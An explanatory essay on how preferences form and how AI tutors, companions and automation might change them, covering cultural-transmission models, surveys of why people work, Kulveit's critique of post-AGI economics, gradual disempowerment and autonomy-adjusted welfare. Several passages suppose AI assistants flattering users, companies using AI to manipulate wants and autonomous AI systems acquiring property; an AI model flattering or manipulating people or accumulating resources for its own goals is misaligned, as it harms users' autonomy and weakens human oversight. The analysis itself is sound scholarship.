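With Δa at 0.6 and Δb at 0.2, the success rates at q = 0.5 are 0.3 and 0.1, as before, and trait a again reaches 55 per cent in the first generation. But as trait a spreads, parents who have it put less effort into passing it on, and the other parents put more into passing on trait b. Trait a stops spreading at Δa / (Δa + Δb), or 75 per cent, where both success rates are 0.15. Any population that starts with both traits ends up there. Bisin and Verdier also show that parents as a whole put too much effort into competing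 to pass on their traits.

Lasting variety depends on cultural substitution, in which parents make less effort to pass on their trait when it is already common. If they instead try harder, perhaps because they can send their children to a school full of like-minded families, the population may become uniform. Variety can also take the form of polarisation. *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission* (Bisin and Verdier, 2023) describes a model by Wu and Zhang with left-wing, centrist and right-wing parents. If parents at each extreme mind the opposite extreme at least twice as much as they mind the centre, the centrists eventually disappear.

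### An illustration with AI tutors and companions

In all these models, children learn from other people. Some recent work examines what AI changes. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) extends the worry about feedback loops and lock-in to culture in general. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) points out that recommender systems influence both what people share and who shares with whom.

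Bisin and Verdier's equations can be adapted to show how parents might respond. Their 2023 review describes a model by Carvalho in which schools or mainstream media, rather than randomly chosen adults, pass on a mainstream trait. An AI tutor or companion could play the same role. The extension below uses invented numbers and is only an illustration.

Suppose that among children who don't take after their parents, a fraction m learn from an AI tutor instead of from other adults, and that the tutor passes on trait a with probability z. The equation gains one term:

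change in q = q · (1 − q) · (da − db) + m · (z − q) · k

Here k is the share of children whose parents fail to pass on their trait directly, which is 0.8 in the example. With a quarter of those children learning from AI, the first generation changes as follows:

| What the AI tutor passes on | z | Change in trait a |
|---|---|---|
| No AI tutor | – | +5 points |
| The mix among today's adults | 0.5 | +5 points |
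| The mix in older writing, when fewer people had trait a | 0.4 | +3 points |
| Never trait a | 0 | −5 points |

The third row shows a mild form of value lock-in. In the last row, the tutor reverses the change even though parents with trait a succeed three times as often as other parents. If success rates stayed fixed, trait a would eventually die out.

Parents who can choose their effort would resist more. Those with trait a would see that their children were now less likely to pick it up elsewhere, and would raise their success rate from 30 to 37.5 per cent in the first generation. Trait a would then settle at about 43 per cent of the population, compared with 75 per cent without the tutor.

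This would affect the forecasts of spending on human work. Suppose people with trait a spend 40 per cent of their budgets on human-intrinsic goods, people with trait b spend 10 per cent, and everyone has the same income. Human-intrinsic goods would then account for 32.5 per cent of spending in the long run without the AI tutor and about 23 per cent with it. An economist who assumed that today's even split between the traits would last would predict 25 per cent. The gap matters, but is smaller than the effects of prices and incomes in the earlier example, and it takes generations to appear.

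Parents might also buy an AI tutor that teaches their religion, which would raise their success rate instead of competing with them. In a model by Hauk and Mueller, which the 2023 review also covers, a group's leader may earn money from members' efforts to pass on their trait, and so can gain when outsiders become more hostile. In the example, if Δb rises from 0.2 to 0.6, trait a falls from 75 to 50 per cent of the population, but the total effort of the parents who have it rises by a third. A company selling tutoring apps to anxious parents would have a similar reason to sustain their anxiety.

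Flattering assistants could have the opposite effect. Della Lena and Panebianco (2021) found that a minority trait can die out when parents misjudge how common their own trait is. Suppose 10 per cent of people have trait a, but they believe 40 per cent do because their assistants agree with them so readily. With Δa at 0.6, they would aim for a success rate of 0.36 instead of the 0.54 that would be best for them.

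Young adults also learn from colleagues, and automation may change who those colleagues are. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) presents a model in which beginners acquire the skill of the expert they work for. When machines take over entry-level tasks, the best experts may need fewer beginners, so some beginners work for less skilled experts instead. Output rises immediately, but later growth can slow, even if the number of entry-level jobs stays the same. The model does not include preferences, but if beginners also learn from experts which parts of a job are worth caring about, automation would change what they learn.

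### Working when a machine could do the job

Automation may change how people feel about work before it takes any jobs. *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026) models workers who value not only pay but also producing something useful and knowing that it depends on them. A credible machine alternative weakens their sense that the work depends on them, even if the employer never buys the machine. A tutor may teach as well as she did last year and still feel that her work matters less, because her pupils would now manage without her.

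Suppose a teacher accepts £30,000 a year because knowing that her pupils depend on her is worth another £6,000 to her. A company then demonstrates an AI tutor that does equally good work, and that value falls to £2,000. If wages adjust fully, the school has to pay her £34,000 to keep her. If they adjust only halfway and she stays, she gets £32,000 and is £2,000 worse off than before.

The demonstration can also create demand for the machine. Suppose the AI tutor costs £32,000 a year to run. Before the demonstration, the school would have kept the human tutor at £30,000. Afterwards she costs £34,000, so the developer can license the machine for £33,000 and make £1,000 in profit. Yet the same lessons now use £2,000 more of society's resources than if nobody had seen the machine. Gans calls this effect on workers a "meaning externality" and finds that it can make profitable development socially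 harmful. He also finds that a better machine improves what people get, while publicity alone only makes human work feel less valuable.

The tutor's preferences are best read as fixed throughout. She wants to make a difference as much as she ever did, but she makes less of one because her circumstances have changed. If the demonstration turned out to be a fraud, her satisfaction should return in full. Her preferences would change if, for example, she stopped caring whether her pupils needed her. Bowles's argument suggests that this could happen after years beside the machine, but Gans's result doesn't depend on it.

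It is less clear how many people care about being needed in this way, and whether AI affects the jobs where they do. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares measures of how easily machines could do each occupation with how satisfying and meaningful workers say it is. In data from 2013, the most automatable jobs tended to be less satisfying and less meaningful. By 2023 that relationship had disappeared, because language models can do parts of jobs such as teaching and therapy. The paper uses different measures of automation for the two years, which may explain some of the contrast.

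*Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) reports that the job tasks most exposed to AI are disproportionately those that workers associate with joy and agency, such as creative work and work they can do in their own way. Exposure means only that AI could help with a task or do it. A teacher who uses AI to draft worksheets may enjoy planning lessons less, or may have more time for pupils.

### Why people say they work

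In the simplest economic models, work is a burden that people accept only for pay. Jacobs (2026) tested this in *What is Work For?* with a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India. The organisation More in Common ran the survey with support from Google DeepMind. Jacobs works at both Google DeepMind and Oxford.

Some 81 per cent of respondents said they were satisfied with their jobs. Jacobs sorted workers by their main motive:

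| Main motive | Share of workers |
|---|---|
| Intrinsic (purpose, learning, contributing to society) | One third |
| Transactional (pay and benefits) | 26 per cent |
| Community (belonging and company) | 23 per cent |
| Status (recognition and prestige) | 17 per cent |

These proportions were similar across income levels and between white-collar and blue-collar workers. A basic income (a guaranteed payment that doesn't require work) might therefore leave workers at every pay level with losses that money doesn't cover.

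Jacobs also asked how large a guaranteed income would persuade people to leave their jobs. Most would leave for an income equal to their salary, but 20 per cent would stay even if offered 120 per cent of it. That share was 21 per cent among low earners, 18 per cent among middle earners and 22 per cent among high earners. The median intrinsic worker wanted 80 per cent of their salary to leave, and the median transactional worker wanted 70 per cent. After Jacobs controlled for income, occupation, country and other differences, the average gap between the two groups was about two percentage points, or five to six once he allowed for people who refused every offer.

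Pay is clearly not the only reason people work, and a fifth of them refused every offer in the survey. But someone who earns £30,000 and would give up the job for £24,000 must find that the effort and lost time outweigh the purpose and company by about £6,000 a year. The typical worker in the survey would still rather not work if their income stayed the same. The motives also predict less than their names suggest, since nearly one in four intrinsic workers refused the top offer, only slightly more than the one in five among all workers.

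The offers were hypothetical, and they concerned one person leaving while everyone else kept working. Someone who gives up their job today can still meet friends who have jobs, and tell people what they used to do. If automation removed most jobs at once, they might lose more than they expected, or they might lose less because nobody would think it odd not to have a job.

*Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (Scripter, 2026) describes a common reply to worries about meaning, that people can find the same goods elsewhere, often in better activities. Jacobs's results give this reply some support, since people who valued their jobs for non-monetary reasons were more likely to say they would volunteer or do something similar if they had the income but could no longer do the job.

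A single survey can't show whether preferences are changing. It records what people want after growing up in societies where most adults work. If Bowles is right that work forms some of these wants, people who never had a job might not miss what today's workers would miss. Today's workers would consider that a loss, but their grandchildren couldn't recognize it as one and might only find the workers' attachment to their jobs odd.

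### Economic security and values

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart made the best-known claim that prosperity changes values. He argued that conditions early in life shape people's core values, and that a society's values change as younger generations replace older ones. People who grow up safe tend to give more weight to freedom and self-expression, and less to order and material security, than people who grow up poor or in danger. Kanwal and Tran report that in large cross-national surveys, differences in values between generations are closely linked to economic security and stable institutions.

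On this account, preferences change slowly even if conditions change quickly. If about one sixtieth of the adult population turns over each year, and new adults are 30 percentage points more likely to hold some value than those they replace, the share of adults who hold it rises by half a percentage point a year. After a decade of very rapid automation, that share would be only five points higher.

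The direction of change would depend on who benefits. Inglehart's theory concerns how secure people feel, and automation could raise average income while making most people less secure. In the opening example, income triples but labour's share falls to 30 per cent. Children whose parents own part of the machines would experience growing up in that rich economy very differently from children whose parents fear losing their jobs.

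*Macroeconomic Conditions When Young Shape Job Preferences for Life* (Cotofan, Cassar, Dur and Meier, 2023) compared Americans who reached adulthood in different regions and years since the 1920s. People who came of age in bad economic times gave higher priority to income for the rest of their lives, while those who came of age in good times cared more about meaning. If this holds for automation, a generation that starts work during mass layoffs could put pay first for decades, even if the economy later becomes very rich.

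As in the surveys of values, people in these studies were not randomly assigned to a prosperous childhood. Rich countries also differ from poor ones in education, religion and government. Comparing regions and years within one country removes some of these differences but not all. A person who says that pay matters most may be expressing a belief that jobs are easy to lose. That belief could outlast the bad times without any change in what she ultimately wants.

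Inglehart's standard measure has another flaw that matters for automation. It asks people to choose the two most important of four national goals: keeping order, giving people more say in government, fighting rising prices and protecting free speech. Clarke and Dutt objected in *Measuring Value Change in Western Industrialized Societies* (1991) that the list includes inflation but not unemployment. When people began worrying about jobs instead of prices, as many did in the early 1980s, fewer chose the goal about prices, and the survey counted them as less concerned with material things. Mass layoffs while prices were falling would probably have the same effect, unless researchers added a question about jobs.

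## The objection that economic models take human preferences for granted

Economists have models of how habits, work and upbringing form preferences, but they rarely use these models to forecast an automated economy. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher at Charles University in Prague, criticises this in a February 2026 essay, "Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. Kulveit thinks most economic models of a world with AGI are irrelevant or misleading because they change a few numbers and keep the structure of today's economy.

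He considers the mathematics usually right. To build a model, an economist reduces a complicated world to perhaps ten quantities and a few equations, and the hard part is deciding what to keep. Economists learned to make those decisions by studying economies that people run for other people.

### What the models assume about people and property

Economists usually model people's preferences as fairly stable and self-interested, and leave the question of where they come from to other fields. Kulveit accepts that this does little harm today, because a model that included the origins of preferences would often make similar predictions. He expects this approach to fail once AI systems are far more capable than people and can easily change what people want.

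Economic models also include only humans as consumers. A company may buy machines, but its profits eventually reach owners and workers, who spend them on what they want. If an AI system owned a data centre and spent the income on its own goals, Kulveit argues, economists should probably count that spending as consumption. This would matter for Imas and Trammell's forecasts, which concern what people buy. If people spent 61 per cent of their budgets on human-intrinsic goods, as in the earlier example, but AI systems did 90 per cent of all spending and bought none of these goods, the goods would receive only about 6 per cent of total spending.

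Most models also assume secure property rights. Kulveit points out that ownership often amounts to a row in a database and depends on a state able and willing to enforce it. A forecast in which people live off their shares for a century is therefore partly a prediction that states will keep enforcing their ownership.

### The five-year-old and her parents

Kulveit compares people living with advanced AI to a five-year-old living with her parents. The child has preferences, but her parents can usually change them. Sometimes they use force or trickery, but often they just point out consequences or introduce her to something new. She will probably share their religion and think well of their country. She also knows so little about the world that an adult could easily exploit her.

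Parents may teach a child to like vegetables, but Kulveit says that the law forbids adults to shape a child's sexual preferences for their own advantage. Some readers doubted that any law puts it that way. One replied that nobody has a good way to track changes in preferences, so the law bans the result instead, by forbidding sexual relationships between adults and minors. Regulators of AI might likewise have to ban certain products or outcomes, since AI's influence on preferences would be just as hard to detect.

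Kulveit suggests that adults may need similar protection from AI. If so, economists could no longer assume that adults are the best judges of their own interests, just as nobody would assume that of children when modelling an economy of under-tens. Another reader replied that liberal societies already restrict addictive products while leaving people free in most other ways, so the protection might need to cover only parts of life.

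The comparison is useful because it includes influence without deception. But parents also control a child's home, food and most of her information, while an adult can consult several assistants and argue with friends. Most of the effect in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues also faded within a year, which counts against the idea that people are already in the child's position. The experiments provide much less evidence about the far more capable systems that Kulveit has in mind.

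### Comparative advantage when workers can be copied

Economists often answer fears about unemployment with the principle of comparative advantage, which holds that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 100 reports or teach 10 lessons, while a human tutor can write one report or teach one lesson. For each lesson taught, the AI system gives up writing 10 reports, while the tutor gives up only one. If there is only one AI system, its owner should keep it writing reports and trade the tutor up to 10 reports for each lesson.

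Kulveit objects that this depends on the AI system having to choose between the two jobs. If its owner can start another copy for 50p an hour, a lesson costs 5p and a report costs half a penny. The tutor should still teach rather than write reports, so the principle of comparative advantage holds, but she can't earn more than 5p an hour. Kulveit notes that the principle is compatible with wages at a ten-thousandth of the minimum wage. At such wages, small frictions, such as people being too slow to work alongside machines, could leave her with no work at all. *on comparative advantage and agi* draws a parallel with horses, which people still keep for entertainment but in far smaller numbers than before the car.

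Copies need computing power, though, which may stay scarce. If demand for chips raised the cost of a copy to £200 an hour, a lesson would cost £20, and the tutor could charge that much. She could also charge more than the AI system if her pupils preferred a human teacher. Her wage therefore depends partly on how strong that preference is and whether it lasts.

### Ten assumptions with a 60 per cent chance each

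Kulveit uses a rough calculation to show how fragile a forecast can be. If a forecast depends on ten assumptions, any of which could reverse its conclusion, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 0.6 per cent (0.6¹⁰).

This works only if the assumptions are independent, and they probably aren't. For example, if AI systems never own property, it is more likely that only humans will consume. Suppose there is an even chance of a familiar future, in which each assumption has a 90 per cent chance of holding, and a strange one, in which each has a 30 per cent chance. Each assumption still has a 60 per cent chance overall, but the chance that all ten hold is about 17 per cent. If the assumptions were always either all true or all false, that chance would be 60 per cent.

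The figure could also be below 0.6 per cent if some assumptions conflict, as Kulveit thinks they sometimes do. For example, some economists treat AI systems as capital that anyone can buy and replicate, yet rely on comparative advantage to keep human labour valuable.

A forecast can also be right when one of its assumptions is wrong. If the ten assumptions were independent and each wrong one had a one in four chance of reversing the conclusion, the conclusion would hold about 35 per cent of the time. Kulveit's calculation is a good reason to state assumptions openly, but it doesn't give the probability that any actual forecast is wrong.

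### Whether the forecasts survive changed preferences

One reader asked for examples of models whose conclusions fail once AI systems become consumers or influence people's preferences. The reader thought forecasts of explosive growth or a shrinking labour share would still hold after both changes.

Kulveit replied with two works he had cited in a footnote, Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* and Philip Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century*. He gave Acemoglu's central assumptions roughly a one in a thousand chance of holding, and Trammell's one in a hundred. He hadn't wanted the essay to be about individual works, so he referred the reader to critiques of both by an AI model, most of which he endorsed. He named Anton Korinek as an economist who avoids the mistake.

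This reply doesn't explain which conclusions would change. The reader seems largely right about growth, because machines that can build and improve more machines could raise output very fast no matter who buys it. Forecasts of the labour share depend more on preferences, as Trammell's own utility function shows.

But both changes that Kulveit describes would probably lower the labour share. AI consumers would have little reason to buy human company, and firms that sell machine-made goods would obviously benefit from making people want those goods. His objection is therefore a bigger problem for Imas than for Trammell, who already expects the labour share to approach zero.

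The objection matters most for conclusions about welfare. A tenfold rise in output, which economists would normally take as good news, would benefit people only if they received much of it and it met wants they had good reason to have.

### The case for a narrow model

Kulveit accepts that a narrow model can be useful if its authors mark its limits clearly. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, take this approach to compare policies such as a basic income and a guaranteed share of capital for everyone. They specify the technology and deliberately leave preferences and market structure open. Their production function is:

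output = F(machines, G(human thinking, AI))

Every machine needs instructions, which can come from people or from AI. Once AI can give all the necessary instructions, thinking is no longer scarce, and the supply of physical machines, including computers and robots, limits growth. Machines' share of income then rises. In one simple version of the equation, their share is 50 per cent when machines and thinking are equally plentiful, and 91 per cent when thinking is ten times as plentiful. Growiec and colleagues conclude that only policies that spread the ownership of such machines, or the income from them, will reduce inequality in a world with this kind of AI.

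The model can also include AI systems that keep some of the gains. A country's people have the same income whether those gains go to foreigners or to autonomous AI, so one equation covers both cases. Suppose total income is 100, with 50 from machines, 10 from human work and 40 from AI services. If autonomous AI systems own a fifth of the machines and half of the AI services, people receive 40 + 10 + 20 = 70.

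Growiec and colleagues give up quantitative predictions for this generality, and they acknowledge that a fuller model might contain forces that weaken or strengthen the trends. This is reasonable for comparing taxes, but the model limits which preferences it can represent. It has a single kind of output, and human thinking is only one way to produce it, so the model can't represent a pupil who wants a human teacher even if a machine would teach equally well. It also assumes that the government can still tax the owners of machines.

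An economist who commented on Kulveit's essay gave a practical reason why models stay close to tradition. Reviewers dislike unfamiliar assumptions and journal editors prefer to avoid risk, so a small change to an established model is much easier to publish.

### Whether values would drift without AI

The economist Robin Hanson expects machines to outcompete people for jobs, but he doesn't see why this would make changing values a much bigger problem. Human cultures can already support a very wide range of values, with no obvious limit, so even without AI, our descendants could hold values we would find alien. He adds that AI systems will at first take on roles similar to people's, including many that people used to fill.

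Hanson grants that AI may speed up change. Faster change matters most to someone who cares about the next century but not the next ten thousand years, because more of it would happen within the period she cares about.

One reply to Hanson is that human biology strongly inclines people towards certain values, and an AI system need not have the same inclinations. History gives some support to both sides. When people took up farming, their societies became less equal and more accepting of slavery, so large changes in values don't require AI. But those changes seem to have followed largely from new technology and a new economy, which makes automation a likely cause of the next large change. People today may have as little say over the values that come next as hunter-gatherers had over those of the farming societies that replaced them.

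Hanson's argument is a good answer to anyone who blames AI for all changes in values, but it doesn't defend economists who assume preferences stay fixed for a century. Changing preferences would make their forecasts wrong, whatever the cause.

### How an economy could stop responding to people

Even if people's preferences never changed, those preferences might lose their influence over what the economy produces. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, choosing what to buy and going on strike. The systems also depend on human work and thought, so they run better when people are kept alive, educated and reasonably content. If machines replaced that work and thought, this dependence would end and people would have less power to steer the systems.

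Kulveit and colleagues think society could drift away from what people want even if every AI system followed its instructions exactly. This concern differs from the more familiar fear that an AI system will disobey its owners or seize power.

According to the paper, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP in the United States, and pay about 60 per cent. People can buy coffee because many others earn a living supplying it, and they can afford it because they earn a living too. In the opening example, workers can buy more after automation, but their share of income falls from 60 to 30 per cent, so what they want has less effect on what companies make. Kulveit and colleagues call this "relative disempowerment".

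A fall in workers' share of income can become an absolute loss when a resource is in fixed supply. If everyone in the example spends a tenth of their income on land, workers' share of the land also falls from 60 to 30 per cent, so they have half as much land even though they are richer in other ways. If AI systems or their owners could also outbid people for energy and raw materials, some necessities could become unaffordable.

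So far this could just be inequality among people, since the other 70 per cent of income might go to human shareholders. The paper makes the stronger claim that human preferences as a whole will matter less. Companies that let AI choose investments and suppliers may outcompete companies that wait for human approval, and the decisions may become too fast and numerous for people to check.

This could happen even with obedient AI. Suppose two owners each have half of all capital, which earns 10 per cent a year, and their AI managers follow their instructions perfectly. One owner reinvests everything, while the other spends half his return on things he enjoys. After 50 years, the second owner has about 9 per cent of the capital, and most of the economy makes machines that make more machines.

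Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff the army and police, and obey most laws voluntarily. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this is a major reason governments have educated people and given them political rights. They cite "rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil and tend to depend less on their citizens' consent. A government funded by taxes on AI companies could also come to depend less on that consent.

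Automated security forces would remove another check on governments. Soldiers and police officers sometimes refuse orders, and governments have to avoid angering the people they recruit from. With AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, a government might be able to stop a protest before it began. Elections could continue, but politicians would have less to lose by ignoring the result.

Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them. Some harmful ones spread, but a custom that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems can also create, choose and pass on ideas, a harmful idea could keep spreading without many human followers. AI could also test new messages much faster than people learn to resist them. Because culture affects preferences as well as reflecting them, people might come to want different things while losing influence over the economy.

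Kulveit and colleagues add that trouble in one of these areas can spread to the others. Companies can use their profits to lobby governments and advertise to the public, as tobacco companies did for decades.

### Objections to gradual disempowerment

People who own machines don't need wages, so widespread share ownership might preserve people's influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Millidge that owning capital doesn't guarantee power in times of rapid growth. England's landed aristocrats lost power to industrial entrepreneurs despite starting in a strong position. But most of their wealth was in land, whereas a modern investment fund can buy shares in new companies when they go public. A bigger problem is that few people own much. Growiec and colleagues cite a Gini coefficient above 0.9 for ownership of public shares in the United States, on a scale where 0 means equal ownership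 and 1 means one person owns everything.

Governments could instead tax the owners and pay everyone a basic income. This might even be easier after full automation, because high taxes would no longer discourage useful human work. Kulveit and colleagues reply that redistribution would make people economically dependent on the state just as they lost their economic power over it.

That is a real danger, but the evidence from oil states is weaker than it may seem. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Pensioners have considerable political influence in many democracies, although most no longer work. These cases suggest that a country with strong institutions can keep listening to people whose work it doesn't need. But these countries still need most of their other citizens to work, so neither case shows what would happen if hardly anyone were needed.

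A further objection is that helpful AI systems would warn their users. If the woman learning Italian had a helpful assistant, it could tell her that she was losing influence and help her organise with others. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates that argue for people's interests. But good advice doesn't remove the conflict between private and shared interests. An honest assistant might tell every company owner that they would all be better off if they all kept people in charge, but that any owner who did so alone would go bankrupt.

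Governments could solve this with rules that apply to everyone, such as compulsory human oversight or higher taxes on AI revenue. Kulveit and colleagues support such measures but consider them mostly stopgaps, because a country that adopted them alone could fall behind others. They have no complete plan and think nobody else does either.

The paper describes a plausible mechanism, but it doesn't estimate how strong or fast the effect would be. It proposes ways to find out, such as measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make, and how much they spend without supervision. If these figures rose a lot while governments and companies remained as responsive to ordinary people as before, that would count against the argument.

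### Measuring welfare when a company has created the want

Economists often defend markets with the first welfare theorem. Under certain conditions, according to the theorem, a competitive market reaches a Pareto efficient outcome, meaning that no other feasible outcome would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. "Better off" here means better by the person's own preferences, and the theorem assumes that nothing in the market affects those preferences.

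Elija Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, argues that economic models can no longer take human preferences for granted when companies can engineer them. In his view, satisfying a preference induced by someone else doesn't benefit a person as much as satisfying one she formed herself. His example is a company that sells an AI service and also runs a technology that changes what its customers want. Those customers can end up worse off even if the service is cheap and supply equals demand.

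Suppose the learner would originally have paid £5 a month for an AI companion. The company then makes her so attached to it that she would pay £30. It charges her £20 and spends £8 running the service, so it makes £12. She gains £10 if we use her new preferences, as the standard measure does, and the total benefit is £22. She loses £15 if we use her original preferences, and the total is a loss of £3.

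Perrier would replace ordinary utility with a measure of welfare that depends on three things:

W(x, r, s)

Here x is what a person consumes, r is the set of rights and freedoms that protect her autonomy, and s describes the institutions around her, including the rules on manipulation. An outcome is "autonomy-Pareto efficient" if, under the same institutions, no feasible alternative would raise one person's W without lowering someone else's. Perrier proves that markets still reach such outcomes if several conditions hold. One is that anyone who manipulates another person's beliefs or preferences must either pay compensation or be subject to rules that govern the manipulation.

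A charge on manipulation could restore this condition. If the company had to pay £15 for the harm to the learner, its £12 profit would become a £3 loss, and it would have no reason to make her attached.

The framework also includes Kulveit's question about AI consumers. To use the framework, someone must decide in advance whether each AI system is a tool, a delegate acting for someone else, or a being whose own welfare counts. That decision may change which outcomes are efficient.

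One objection is that economists could treat autonomy as another good that people want. Perrier accepts this when preferences are stable and free from manipulation. Otherwise, a company could reduce both its customers' autonomy and how much they valued it, and a measure based on their preferences would then show little loss. He also agrees that manipulation is an externality, a harm that a transaction causes and nobody pays for, like pollution, and he thinks AI makes it cheaper and more common.

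In a second 2026 paper, *Post-AGI Economies*, Perrier explains why manipulation is still an unusual externality. Economists can measure the harm from factory smoke by people's existing preferences, but manipulation changes the preferences they would use to measure its harm. It can also undermine redistribution. Suppose a government gives every learner £600, expecting them to spend it on lessons. If a company changes what learners want after the payment arrives but before they spend it, the outcome will differ from the one the government intended.

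Perrier treats a change of preference as benign rather than manipulative if it comes from public information or from a person's own "admissible" learning, but he doesn't say precisely which learning is admissible. People acquire many of their preferences from parents, schools and friends, so the difference between a self-formed preference and an induced one is often unclear. Perrier also doesn't specify how much less an induced preference should count.

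In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) avoids part of this difficulty by measuring people's lasting ability to live well, including their health, relationships and control over their lives. An app that made someone lonelier would score badly even if she loved it. But somebody has to choose what to measure and how much weight to give each part, and the people affected may disagree.

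To apply Perrier's measure to the learner, an economist would need to estimate what she would have wanted without the company's influence. The company could give a random half of its new customers a version without the features that encourage attachment. If, after a year, those customers would pay £5 and the others £30, the features probably added £25 to what people would pay. Economists would still have to decide whether to subtract the £25 from the customers' welfare, since good teachers also change what their pupils want.
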